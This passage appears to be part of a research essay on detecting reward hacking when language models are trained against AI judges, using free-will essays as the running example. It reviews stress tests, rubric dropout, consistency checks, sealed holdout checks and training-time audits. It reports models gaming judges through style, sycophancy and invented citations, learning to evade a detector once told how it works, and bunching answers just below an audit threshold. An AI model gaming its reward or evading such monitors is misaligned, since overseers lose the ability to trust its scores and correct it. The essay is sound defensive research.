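| A's score | 4.58 | 3.97 |
| B's score | 2.29 | 3.97 |
| True quality | 2.29 | 2.65 |

When the developer selects by A alone, B's errors don't affect the choice, so B's score is right on average. The gap between the two scores shows that A overstates the essay's quality by 2.29. When the developer selects by the average, the chosen essay is better, but selection now favors errors in B as well as in A. Both scores are 1.32 too high, and they agree with each other on average, so they don't reveal the overstatement. Penalizing disagreement had a similar double effect in the ensembles of Coste and colleagues.

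A proxy kept out of training is useful only to the extent that its errors are independent of those of the proxy used in training. If A and B shared half of their error variance in this example, an essay chosen using A alone would still have a true quality of 2.29, but its score on B would be 3.44. The gap between the two scores would be only half of A's overstatement.

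## Changing the wording or the question to expose a gamed score

A developer can also test a single judge by changing the text it scores. If an essay on free will scored nine out of ten for its argument, it should still score about nine after someone rewrites it in plainer words, and it should score lower after someone deletes the step the argument depends on. If the plain version scores six and the version without the step still scores nine, the judge was mostly rewarding style.

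This comparison gets around part of the identification limit. As before, a judge's score is the answer's true quality q plus a prompt offset b and an error e. Write y for the essay and y′ for the rewritten version. Both answer the same prompt, so subtracting one score from the other removes the offset:

r(y) − r(y′) = [q(y) − q(y′)] + [e(y) − e(y′)]

If rewriting an answer leaves its quality unchanged, any difference in score comes from error. Four judges who all overrate fluent prose will all give the plain version a lower score, so the test can detect an error they share. The test relies on an outside judgment that the two versions are equally good, which is usually easier to make than a judgment of how good they are.

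The test misses any error that is the same size in both versions, because it cancels out in the equation. A difference between the scores also doesn't show which one is wrong, since the judge might be underrating plain prose rather than overrating fluent prose.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, built a detector on this principle. Their Evaluator Stress Test creates ten variants of an answer. Five change the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and keep the length within 5%. The other five keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. The judge scores all ten. Write Δ_format for the average drop in score across the format variants and Δ_content for the average drop across the content variants. The test statistic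 is

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. A high G means that the score depends more on format than on content. The researchers set the threshold at 0.6 because it best matched human labels of which answers were gamed.

In one of the paper's examples, the judge gave two summaries almost the same score, 8.2 and 8.1 out of 10, while people gave them 5.1 and 7.9. The first had drops of 0.31 for format and −0.12 for content, so G is about 1.6. The second had drops of 0.08 and 0.15, so G is about 0.35. The test separates them correctly, but the paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1, which is true only when neither drop is negative.

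The content variants are a puzzling choice because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, and the researchers used automatic checks to confirm that both kinds of variant did. A judge that scored only meaning would give all ten variants similar scores, so both drops would be near zero and G would be mostly noise. In philosophy, a more useful content variant would damage the argument, for example by removing a premise.

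Akter and colleagues also argue that if G exceeds a threshold τ, the judge overrates the answer by at least τ/(1 − τ) times Δ_content, minus an allowance for imperfect variants. At τ = 0.6 the multiplier is 1.5. For the gamed summary, Δ_content is negative, so the lower bound is negative too and doesn't show that the judge overrated it. The proof also leaves out the judge's error on the reformatted version. Suppose a judge correctly gives a bulleted summary an eight but unfairly gives the same summary a five in paragraph form. The score depends heavily on format, but the judge hasn't overrated the bulleted version.

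The main experiment trained language models on four tasks, including summarization and long answers with citations, with either GPT-4 or a Llama model as the judge. Human raters labeled 1,200 cases. The paper's headline result is 74.2% precision (the share of flagged answers that were gamed) and 78.6% recall (the share of gamed answers that the detector flagged), which combine into an F1 score of 0.763. But these figures are identical to those for the best of the eight pairings of task and judge. The comparison with other methods uses 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall (an F1 of 0.734), which is close to the average of the eight. Disagreement among an ensemble of reward models had an F1 of 0.687 on the same cases.

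Three detectors combined have 71.7% precision and 75.2% recall. One is the stress test, another tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and the third looks for correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning. About 17% of the 1,200 cases, or roughly 205, were gamed, so the combination would catch about 154 of them, miss 51 and raise 61 false alarms. Without the stress test, the combination's F1 falls from 0.734 to 0.694.

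The combination also gave early warning, raising an alarm a median of three checkpoints before people preferred the trained model's answers less than half the time. That warning came from the correlation detector. Over ten checkpoints of training against GPT-4, the correlation between judge and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61, and the detector raised its alarm at checkpoint 4. The detector needs human scores, which makes it much harder to use on free-will essays. The paper's protocol also reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration, so a developer who followed it could not have acted on an alarm at checkpoint 4.

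The stress test does need human scores less often, but it catches only one kind of gaming. Akter and colleagues compared it with the correlation detector on gaming that depends on format and on three kinds that survive reformatting:

| Kind of gaming | Caught by the stress test alone | Caught by judge–human correlation alone | Caught by the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
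| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with whatever the user says | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The worst faults in a philosophical essay, such as a missing premise or a shift between two meanings of a word, resemble the last three rows because they remain whether the essay uses paragraphs or bullet points.

A model that games the score can also learn to pass this test. When the researchers trained models on a description of the test and told them to keep gaming without reacting to the variants, recall fell from 78.6% to 68.7% and false alarms rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. A developer can make this harder by keeping some kinds of rewriting in reserve. With three new kinds, which changed the level of formality, the order of sentences and connecting words like "however", F1 fell only from 0.734 to 0.709.

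The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall in video games and simulated robotics, but these figures are not good evidence for the stress test. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures, on the same 2,156 expert-labeled episodes, for a different detector. That detector combined six methods. None of them perturbed anything, and some compared the proxy directly with the true reward.

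### Changing what the judge asks

The developer can instead keep the same answer and change the question the judge has to settle. Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria such as "uses clear language", and the score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. If the list stays the same throughout training, a model can find a superficial way to meet each criterion. For example, it may get credit for good organization just by opening every answer with a bulleted summary.

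In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to medical prompts from outside the training data. The stronger judge's score, used as the gold measure, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. Constant strictness in the stronger judge wouldn't explain the decline, because it would lower the whole curve without making it turn downward. The decline could still have occurred because the stronger judge became less accurate as the model's style changed, and this can't be ruled out from the curves alone.

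In other runs, the researchers hid a random selection of criteria at each step and calculated the reward from the rest. They hid the same criteria for all answers to the same prompt so that the scores were comparable. The table compares runs on medical and science questions that used every criterion with runs that hid about half. Except for the peak, the figures are averages over steps 400 to 600.

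| | Medical, all criteria | Medical, half hidden | Science, all criteria | Science, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak gold score | 31.2% | 31.5% | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Late gold score | 28.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Criteria credited by the training judge but rejected by the gold judge | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| Score on the training rubrics | 98.0% | 97.6% | 94.8% | 95.7% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On the science questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points when the model saw every criterion. Each condition had only one run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, though smaller models showed similar improvements.

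Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation but treat it only as an intuition. Suppose one answer leads its rivals by four points on a single criterion, while another leads by one point on each of four criteria. If each criterion is independently hidden with probability one half, both answers lead by two points on average. But the first answer's lead is either four or zero, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. Duplicate criteria weaken this effect, because if three criteria reward the same habit, hiding each half the time removes all three only one time in eight. When the researchers hid similar criteria together, gold scores improved further.

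This method reduces gaming more than it detects it. In the medical runs, the scores on the training rubrics were 98.0% and 97.6%, so a developer who saw only those would not know which run had declined more. The same judge is also used throughout. If it accepts an elegant mention of an objection as a reply, and the criterion "answers the strongest objection" is hidden at half of the steps, the model can still learn at the other half to mention objections without answering them. To detect gaming, a criterion would have to stay out of training altogether.

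### Drift inside the models

Other researchers look for warning signs in a model's internal states. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a model can adopt a flattering tone without moving far from the starting model in KL divergence, so that measure alone can miss the change. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to compress each answer into a representation that keeps mainly what helps to predict human preferences. Answers that GPT-4 labeled as gamed lay unusually far from the starting model's answers in this compressed space. The pattern didn't hold in ordinary reward models, where an outlier isn't necessarily overoptimized, according to the earlier paper *InfoRM* (2024). Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal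 Activations*, trained classifiers on the internal activity of one model that had learned from gamed examples and one that had learned from ordinary ones. On models trained on mixtures of the two, the classifiers' F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts. Both methods depend on a judge or a dataset that already identifies gaming. A developer without labeled examples of gamed philosophy would see only that the model's internal states had changed, which could also happen if the model had found a new argument.

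### Philosophers react to wording and order too

The developer needs to know how stable good human judgment is before treating a failed test as a sign of gaming. Experiments showed that irrelevant details sway ordinary people's intuitions. Some philosophers replied that training makes experts more reliable, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls the expertise defense.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of familiar moral cases affects people's verdicts on them. Schwitzgebel's blog post about the study, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), describes two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its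 path. Changing the order of such cases changed professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also changed which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterward, so they were not simply applying settled principles to the cases.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, added a test of framing. They used a version of a puzzle about a disease, in which people tend to choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as lives saved or lives lost. Philosophers were as susceptible as other academics, and those who reported expertise on the issues tested did no better. They also made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects.

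However, order effects may be predictable. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order affects people's verdict on an action only when they normally accept that action and the case immediately before it involves one they reject. A developer who collects human judgments could show the normally accepted action first, or show each order to half of the participants.

A developer can apply the same tests to language models by rewriting the question and comparing the answers. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models had a stronger omission bias, meaning they favored inaction more than people did. In a second study, with 490 people, the researchers found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which people did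 not. Such a model may answer "no" both when asked whether a doctor should stop a treatment and when asked whether the doctor should continue it.

Asking a model about both an action and its opposite gives a check that needs no answer key. If stopping and continuing are the only options, a model that answers yes to stopping 30% of the time should answer yes to continuing 70% of the time. If it answers yes to each 30% of the time, the two rates add up to 60% instead of 100%, and the missing 40 points come from the wording. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) uses the same principle to audit how models handle negation in moral dilemmas, with the correct pattern of answers fixed in advance.

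People and untrained models can thus fail these tests without having been optimized to please a judge, so it is more informative to measure how the results change during training. If restating essays in plain words lowers their scores by half a point before training and by a point and a half afterward, training has made the scores more dependent on style.

### Checking answers against each other

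Other consistency checks use several related questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed them in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) for tasks where people can't tell which answers are right but can tell which combinations of answers must be wrong. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his or her record.

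*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can charge it 60 cents for each of two bets, one on each candidate, that pay a dollar if the candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar, so the profit is at least 20 cents. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate when compared with the actual outcomes. That is encouraging, but nobody had trained those forecasters to be consistent. A model can avoid losing money to this trader by giving every question and its opposite a 50% chance, even though those forecasts contain no information about the answers.

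For moral questions, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests transitivity. A model that calls lying worse than stealing and stealing worse than breaking a promise should also call lying worse than breaking a promise. The researchers asked for each comparison in both orders because models often favor an option for its position. Any three situations allow eight patterns of answers, two of them circular, so random guessing would be inconsistent about a quarter of the time. But a model that always chose the longer description would be perfectly consistent. Some philosophers, including Larry Temkin, also deny that "better than" is always transitive, in which case a circular pattern might not be a mistake.

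A more demanding check is to test an answer's commitments in other cases. Suppose a model's essay says that a hypnotized man isn't free because someone else chose his desires. The developer can ask the model about a woman who wants a car because of an advertisement, and about a child whose parents deliberately taught him to love music. The model can extend the principle to these cases, give it up, or name a relevant difference, such as the woman's ability to reflect on the advertisement. If it calls the woman free without doing any of these, its position has a gap that wasn't visible in the original essay. A model that passes may still be wrong, since coherence is only weak evidence of truth.

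### Four variants of a free-will essay

Suppose a judge gives nine out of ten to each of three essays defending compatibilism, the view that people can act freely even if earlier causes determined everything they do. A philosopher prepares four variants of each essay. One restates the argument in short, plain sentences. Another credits the essay to an unknown author instead of a famous one. A third reverses the order of the essay's two examples. The last keeps the argument but replaces the conclusion with the claim that nobody ever acts freely, which the argument doesn't support. The scores below are invented.

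| Version | What the score should do | Essay A | Essay B | Essay C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Plain restatement | Stay | 8.8 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Names swapped | Stay | 8.9 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Cases in reverse order | Stay | 8.7 | 8.0 | 8.8 |
| Conclusion replaced | Fall | 4.0 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| Average drop for the three wording changes | | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Share of the drop due to wording | | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

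The last row is an adapted form of the ratio G. It divides the average drop from changing the wording by the sum of that drop and the drop from replacing the conclusion. Essay B loses 2.6 points when rewritten in plain words, but only half a point when its conclusion contradicts its argument. With a threshold of 0.6, the test would flag B and pass the other two.

Essay C has the lowest ratio even though its argument fails. It first says that a thief could have done otherwise, meaning that he would have acted differently if he had wanted to. It then concludes that he could have done otherwise in the stronger sense that nothing made his action inevitable. All four variants keep this shift in meaning, so they can't show how it affects the score. A variant that replaced "could have done otherwise" with its intended meaning each time would probably expose the gap, but someone has to suspect the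 fault before writing that variant.

Essay A's five-point drop is also ambiguous. The judge may have penalized a conclusion that no longer follows, or it may just score compatibilism higher. To find out which, the philosopher could take an essay that argues against free will and give it a compatibilist conclusion. If its score rises, the judge is rewarding the conclusion.

Detecting small differences takes repeated measurements. If the judge's grades for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two single grades has a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is larger than any of the changes for A and C except those for the replaced conclusion. Averaging over 20 essays reduces that standard deviation to about 0.16. If the developer chose the essays for their high scores, the judge should also grade the originals again, because some of those scores were high by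 chance.

### When a changed answer is reasonable

All of these tests assume that someone can tell which changes should affect the score. That is fairly easy with formatting changes such as bullet points, but philosophers often argue through what Daniel Dennett called intuition pumps, stories designed to draw out a particular intuition. In one version of such a story, neuroscientists might "steer" a man's decisions, and in another they might "influence" them. An automatic similarity check might accept the second version as a paraphrase, but influence leaves the man more room to decide for himself, so a judge that scores the two differently may be responding to a real difference. Dennett advised varying the details of such a story to see which ones the intuition depends on. A change in the score can therefore help identify those details, as well as warn that the score is being gamed.

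Changing the point of view raises the same problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The verdicts of four models were fairly stable under small surface edits but changed a lot when the story was told from a different point of view. The verdict arguably should stay the same if the facts do, but a careful reader may trust "I apologized at once" less than the same report from a bystander, because people describing their own quarrels choose what to mention.

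Changing a question sometimes gives a real reason to change the answer. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people who read ambiguous dilemmas initially favored breaking a rule about 57% of the time, and each of three kinds of added context made them favor it more. A model that ignored this context would give more stable answers than these people did, but its judgment would not obviously be better.

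Arguments can also have this effect. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) asked models to take a position and then challenged it with a philosophical argument, such as Dennett's view that a stable self is a story the brain tells. The models gave way at least partly in 23.3% to 86.7% of answers, depending on the model. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although a philosopher who reads Dennett and changes their mind may be reasoning well. Two human raters applying the benchmark's definition agreed on whether the model had given way in only 70% of a sample of 30 answers.

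A developer can reduce these doubts by deciding what counts as the same argument before looking at any scores. Philosophers from rival schools could compare each variant with the original without knowing how the judge had graded either. Human checkers in the stress-test study agreed with the automatic checks on 87% of the variants they examined, and the rate would probably be lower for thought experiments. If a Kantian and a utilitarian disagree about whether a rewrite weakened the argument, the developer should leave that variant out, because a lower score could be correct.

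## Holding checks back and revealing them in stages

A test becomes less informative once a developer trains models to pass it. The stress test of Akter and colleagues caught fewer gamed answers after the researchers trained models on a description of it. To guard against this, a developer can keep a reserved check, which is a test withheld from training and model selection. A reserved check doesn't have to be more accurate than the judge used in training, as long as it hasn't influenced which essays or models the developer kept.

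### Plausibility as a test

The computer engineer Wei Dai, known for work on cryptocurrency and decision theory, would hold back the most basic check, whether a philosophical answer seems plausible to people. Dai proposed this in 2024 on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *The Cognitive-Theoretic Model of the Universe*, a review of Chris Langan's theory of everything. Readers struggled to judge the theory. One, who has a doctorate in programming languages, checked a passage that defines a "grammar" and found no rules for deriving anything from it. Another, after more than 40 hours of conversation with Langan, thought the theory pointed to a precise structure. Dai imagined people having the same trouble with complex philosophy from superintelligent AIs that might or might not be good at philosophy.

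Another participant remarked, perhaps as a joke, that developers can luckily train AIs to give plausible-sounding answers. Dai replied that this would probably make it even harder to tell whether an AI is competent. People who start out confused about philosophy can come to find incompatible systems plausible, depending on the path they take. Dai gives the analytic, continental and non-Western traditions as examples. Dai would rather train the AI without optimizing for plausibility, have independent reasons to expect it to be good at philosophy, and use plausibility only to detect errors in that process.

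The other participant doubted that any such training method would work, arguing that all training ends up optimizing for how good somebody thinks an answer is. On this view, imitating human philosophers rewards plausibility indirectly, because of how people choose their answers, and passing consistency checks is one kind of plausibility. An environment where good philosophy helps the AI achieve something else might make it capable, but the participant had no idea what that environment would look like, and a capable AI might still not give people its best answers.

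This reply is right that somebody has to find a consistency check sensible before using it. But a check chosen for its plausibility can still work as a test if the developer hasn't optimized against it. In the earlier example with two equally noisy proxies, selecting essays by A alone left B's score right on average.

The weaker part of Dai's plan is the process that people are supposed to trust on other grounds. Dai would ideally have people solve metaphilosophy first, which means working out what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview with Dai, discusses whether they must do so before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. Without a trusted process, a developer whose model fails the plausibility test will probably change something and try again, and so end up selecting for plausibility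 after all. If an incompetent model has a 10% chance of passing, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one will pass.

### How a sealed test wears out

Statisticians know this problem from holdout sets, which are data set aside to check conclusions drawn from other data. The check is sound if the analyst uses it once, but analysts usually reuse the holdout, and their later models come to depend on it in complicated ways (IBM Research, 2015).

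Suppose a developer holds back 100 yes-or-no items and tests 1,000 models that guess at random. Each model gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the 1,000 is expected to get about 66 right. A single guesser would do that well less than once in a thousand tries, so the score looks like evidence of skill, but the model is still guessing and will get only about half of new items right.

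If the developer fixes all k models before seeing any results, the best score overstates the winner's ability by at most √(log k / (2n)) on average, where n is the number of items. This is the earlier bound for best-of-n selection, √(2v log K), with v set to the variance of a guesser's score, 1/(4n). For 1,000 models, the bound is 19 percentage points with 100 items and 1.9 points with 10,000. Because k appears only inside a logarithm, the developer can compare many models chosen in advance on a fairly small set of items.

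The set wears out much faster if the developer uses each score to decide what to do next. Suppose the developer looks at every guesser's score, reverses all the answers of those that scored below half, and then lets the whole group vote on each item. A guesser's score differs from 50 by about four on average, so after the reversals each guesser matches the answer key on about 54% of items. A vote of many such guessers is much more accurate than any one of them. With k guessers and n items, the vote matches the key on an item with a probability of about Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this kind of attack in their 2015 work on leaderboards for machine-learning contests.

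| Guessers scored on 100 items | Best single guesser | Vote, exact scores | Vote, noisy scores | Either method on new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 62% | 79% | 64% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 99% | 87% | 50% |

In the fourth column, the developer sees each score only after someone has added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points.

A developer who keeps every small change that raises the sealed score and undoes those that lower it is doing something similar without intending to. As a Google blog post explains, each such choice multiplies the number of analyses that could follow, so it is often impossible to describe the whole experiment in advance and correct for it.

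### Revealing less with each answer

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) adapts a method from privacy research. Reports that reveal almost nothing about any single record in a dataset also give an analyst little to overfit. The procedure compares a result on the training data with the same result on the holdout. If the two are close, it reports only the training result, which the analyst already had. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, it reports the holdout result with a little random noise added. KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015) describes how the procedure prevented overfitting in a demonstration inspired by Freedman's paradox, in which variables unrelated to an outcome seem to predict it because the analyst picked them using the same data.

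With exact scores, the vote's success depends on k/n, so about n scores are enough to wear out a set of n items. When the noise is much larger than the ordinary sampling error, success depends on k/n², so the set lasts for roughly n² scores. With 10,000 items and the same noise as in the table, a thousand scores would raise the vote's accuracy only from 50% to 50.5%. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a guarantee for the thresholded version. The holdout has to grow only with the logarithm of the total number of questions and, roughly, with the square root of the number of times the two results differ by more than the threshold. An analyst who seldom overfits can therefore ask a very large number of questions.

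Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports a new score without adding noise, but only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points and a previous best of 60%, a developer whose new model gets 63% sees only "60%". Ignoring constants, the error in the reported best score is at most the cube root of log(kn)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of items. For 1,000 submissions, that bound is about 12 percentage points with 10,000 items, but with 100 items it is about 49 points, which is too large to be useful.

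A philosophy department could perhaps write a few hundred good items, which is too few for these guarantees to help much. The developer has to limit how much the test results reveal instead. Reporting only "pass" or "fail" is not enough, because the vote used only whether each guesser had scored above half. Retiring the whole set at the first failure is much safer. Suppose the developer tests up to ten models in turn on the same 100 items, with a pass mark of 65. Each model is tested only if all the earlier ones passed, so the results can't have steered the developer toward one model rather than another, and the items are used on at most ten models. A guesser has a 0.18% chance of passing, so the chance that any of ten guessers passes is below 2%. If the developer saw exact scores, the ten results could come out in about 10²⁰ ways, each of which might lead to a different next model.

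### A staged protocol

A developer training a model to write essays on free will could combine these ideas in five steps:

1. Sort the checks by the kind of error each would catch, and put some of every kind into each of several groups.
2. Have people outside the training team write and seal the groups, and publish a digital fingerprint of each group so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
3. Before opening a group, write down the results that would count as healthy and what the team will do if it gets others.
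4. Raise the optimization pressure by a planned amount and save the model.
5. Open one group, grade both the saved model and the starting model on it, and retire the group.

The checks might look like this:

| Kind of error | Sealed check | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Broken argument | A new argument with one premise deleted | It accepts the argument as complete |
| Evasion | A new objection to the position in the model's essay | It praises the objection but doesn't answer it |
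| Dropped commitment | A new case covered by the essay's principle | It contradicts the principle without explanation |
| Emptiness | A request for something that would count against its view | It can't name anything |

If each group of checks covered only one kind of error, the developer might reveal the group on evasion at the second stage, when the model still answered objections, and not notice that the model had stopped answering them by the fourth. Some checks also have to apply to the model's own essays, because a model could spot missing premises in other people's arguments and still omit premises from its own. Yang and colleagues' method of hiding rubric criteria at random does not keep any criteria in reserve, because each hidden criterion comes back at later steps.

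The written predictions keep a developer who sees the model fail on evasion from deciding afterward that the objections were unfair. Wang and colleagues followed this practice in their experiments on rent-seeking. They froze their hypotheses, measures and decision rules before each experiment, and logged every later change along with the data they had seen by then. The log lets readers judge whether a change was innocent. For instance, it records that the team rewrote the judges' instructions after looking at raw outputs and threw away all the earlier verdicts.

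The last stage should apply at least as much pressure as the developer eventually plans to use. In best-of-n selection, groups of checks opened at 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates would probably miss a fault that affects only the top thousandth of answers. A fifth group opened at 1,024 would have a reasonable chance of catching it.

Five groups with 20 checks of each of the four kinds would take 400 checks. If a healthy model passes 80% of them, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points for a whole group of 80 and 9 points for a single kind. A drop in one kind would therefore stand out only if the pass rate fell to around 60%. Smaller groups would allow more stages but make each stage less sensitive.

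### Passing old checks and failing new ones

Once a group of checks is retired, it is no longer held in reserve, so the team may study it and use it to fix the model. This makes comparing old and new groups informative. Suppose two groups are already open and the developer opens a third, with the following results (the numbers are invented).

| | Starting model | Current model |
|---|---|---|
| Two opened groups (160 checks) | 60% | 85% |
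| Fresh group (80 checks) | 60% | 65% |

The current model scores 20 points higher on the opened groups than on the fresh one. This gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Harder fresh checks don't explain it either, because the starting model did no worse on them. Most of the 25-point gain is therefore specific to the checks the team had seen, and the 5-point gain on the fresh group is too small to distinguish from zero.

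If the current model instead did badly on both old and new checks, the developer would suspect a general decline rather than a fit to particular items. If nobody had used the opened groups after their retirement, tuning would not easily explain a gap like the one in the table, and the developer should look for a leak.

A newly opened group of checks can also help show when a decline began. The team made and saved a model at every stage before any of its members had seen these checks, so it can grade all of the saved models on them. If the models from stages one to four pass 64%, 71%, 73% and 62% of the checks, quality by this measure probably peaked around the second or third stage. These scores are a rough substitute for the gold curve, and a developer who receives a late alarm can use them to estimate how far back to go.

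Passing both old and fresh checks is weaker evidence. Holding a check back prevents the developer from selecting models that exploit its errors, but it doesn't remove errors the check shares with the judge used in training, such as treating an elegant mention of an objection as an answer to it.

### How sealed philosophy leaks

Sealed checks are also harder to keep secret in philosophy than in arithmetic. Anyone can generate a sum that nobody has written down, but a new puzzle about free will is likely to be a variation on a published one. The model was probably trained on the published puzzle and several replies to it, so it can give the accepted answer without working it out. Unpublished checks can leak through carelessness too, for example if the team sends them to a commercial model for grading and its operator keeps the text for training.

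Writing checks in pairs can test for this kind of leak. One check follows a famous case, and the other looks like it but has a different answer. In an altered version of the trolley problem, for example, the side track might be empty or have only a photograph of a person on it. A model that still weighs one life against five in the altered version is repeating what it has read. If it does well on the famous cases and badly on the altered ones, its score on the famous cases is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

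Information about the checks can also leak more subtly, through shared taste, even if every check is new and nobody outside the sealing team has seen it. The people who write and grade the checks studied much the same books as the people whose ratings trained the judge, so they tend to admire the same qualities, such as a judicious tone and a modest conclusion. These standards are public, so a model can learn them and satisfy graders it has never encountered.

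Checks with a planted fault suffer less from shared taste, because the author is known to have deleted a premise. The developer could also recruit graders from rival schools, or seal expert ratings of critiques like those that Cooper and colleagues collected. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter suggested testing AIs on philosophical cases where people are confident of the right view. These cases would make convenient sealed checks, but shared taste affects them badly, because the model has met the confident answers most often. Another commenter wanted to ask whether the basic norms that an AI follows in its philosophy seem plausible in their own right. This would be a useful question for people who had played no part in the training. It still relies on plausibility, though, and like any other check it would lose its value if the developer asked it repeatedly and adjusted the model after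 each answer.

### Audits during training

A developer could also spend trusted judgments during training instead of saving them up. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding random audits to the runs in which they trained a Qwen model against a Qwen proxy. An answer that escaped the audit earned its proxy score as usual. An audited answer earned

gold score − F × max(0, rent − τ)

where rent is, as before, the proxy score minus the gold score, τ is a tolerance and F sets the size of the fine. The researchers chose τ so that only a tenth of the starting model's answers would exceed it. They then varied the chance of an audit while keeping that chance multiplied by F equal to one, so the expected fine for a given excess was always the same. Some economic theories of crime predict that rare, severe penalties and frequent, mild ones will then deter equally well.

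The gold score now influenced training, so it could no longer be a neutral measure of the results. The researchers instead counted how often the Gemma judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. The last column gives the capture index, the share of the proxy's gain that is rent.

| Condition | Share of answers audited | F | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
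| No audits | 0% | – | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| In between | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| Gold score without a fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 0.05 |
| Gold score for every answer | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | −0.26 |

With the expected fine held fixed, each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the win rate by 0.039 (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Rare, severe audits halved the capture index but barely raised the win rate, from 0.666 with no audits to 0.672, so a developer who watched only the index would have thought the audits had worked.

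Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to erratic training signals, because a few heavily fined answers dominate each update of the model when audits are rare. The fines probably produced most of the improvement, although frequent audits also put more of the gold score into training. Using the gold score for 5% of answers without any fine raised the win rate by only 0.014, compared with 0.043 with the fine. Each of these conditions had just three runs, and the results for the 5% audits varied a good deal.

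The researchers triggered targeted audits when the two proxies disagreed by more than a fixed margin. These audits reached a higher win rate than random audits, but they also checked more answers than planned. The gain per thousand audits was about the same, at 0.0026 for targeted audits and 0.0028 for random ones at the 5% rate. Targeting also gives the model a threshold to avoid. Economists look for this kind of avoidance in tax records, where incomes sometimes bunch just below the point at which a higher rate begins. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers just below the audit threshold than a smooth curve would predict, compared with 0.1% more in runs with random audits. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.2% to 7.6%, includes zero, so this is only a hint that the model had learned the rule.

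These audits fed their results into training, and the experiments measured whether the threat of an audit improved a model's answers, not whether an auditor could detect from the audits alone that a run had gone bad. The audits also used a gold reward, which a developer working on free-will essays doesn't have. Expert ratings could take its place, and the results suggest rating many randomly chosen essays with small penalties rather than a few with large ones, at least for models of 1 to 2 billion parameters like those in the study.

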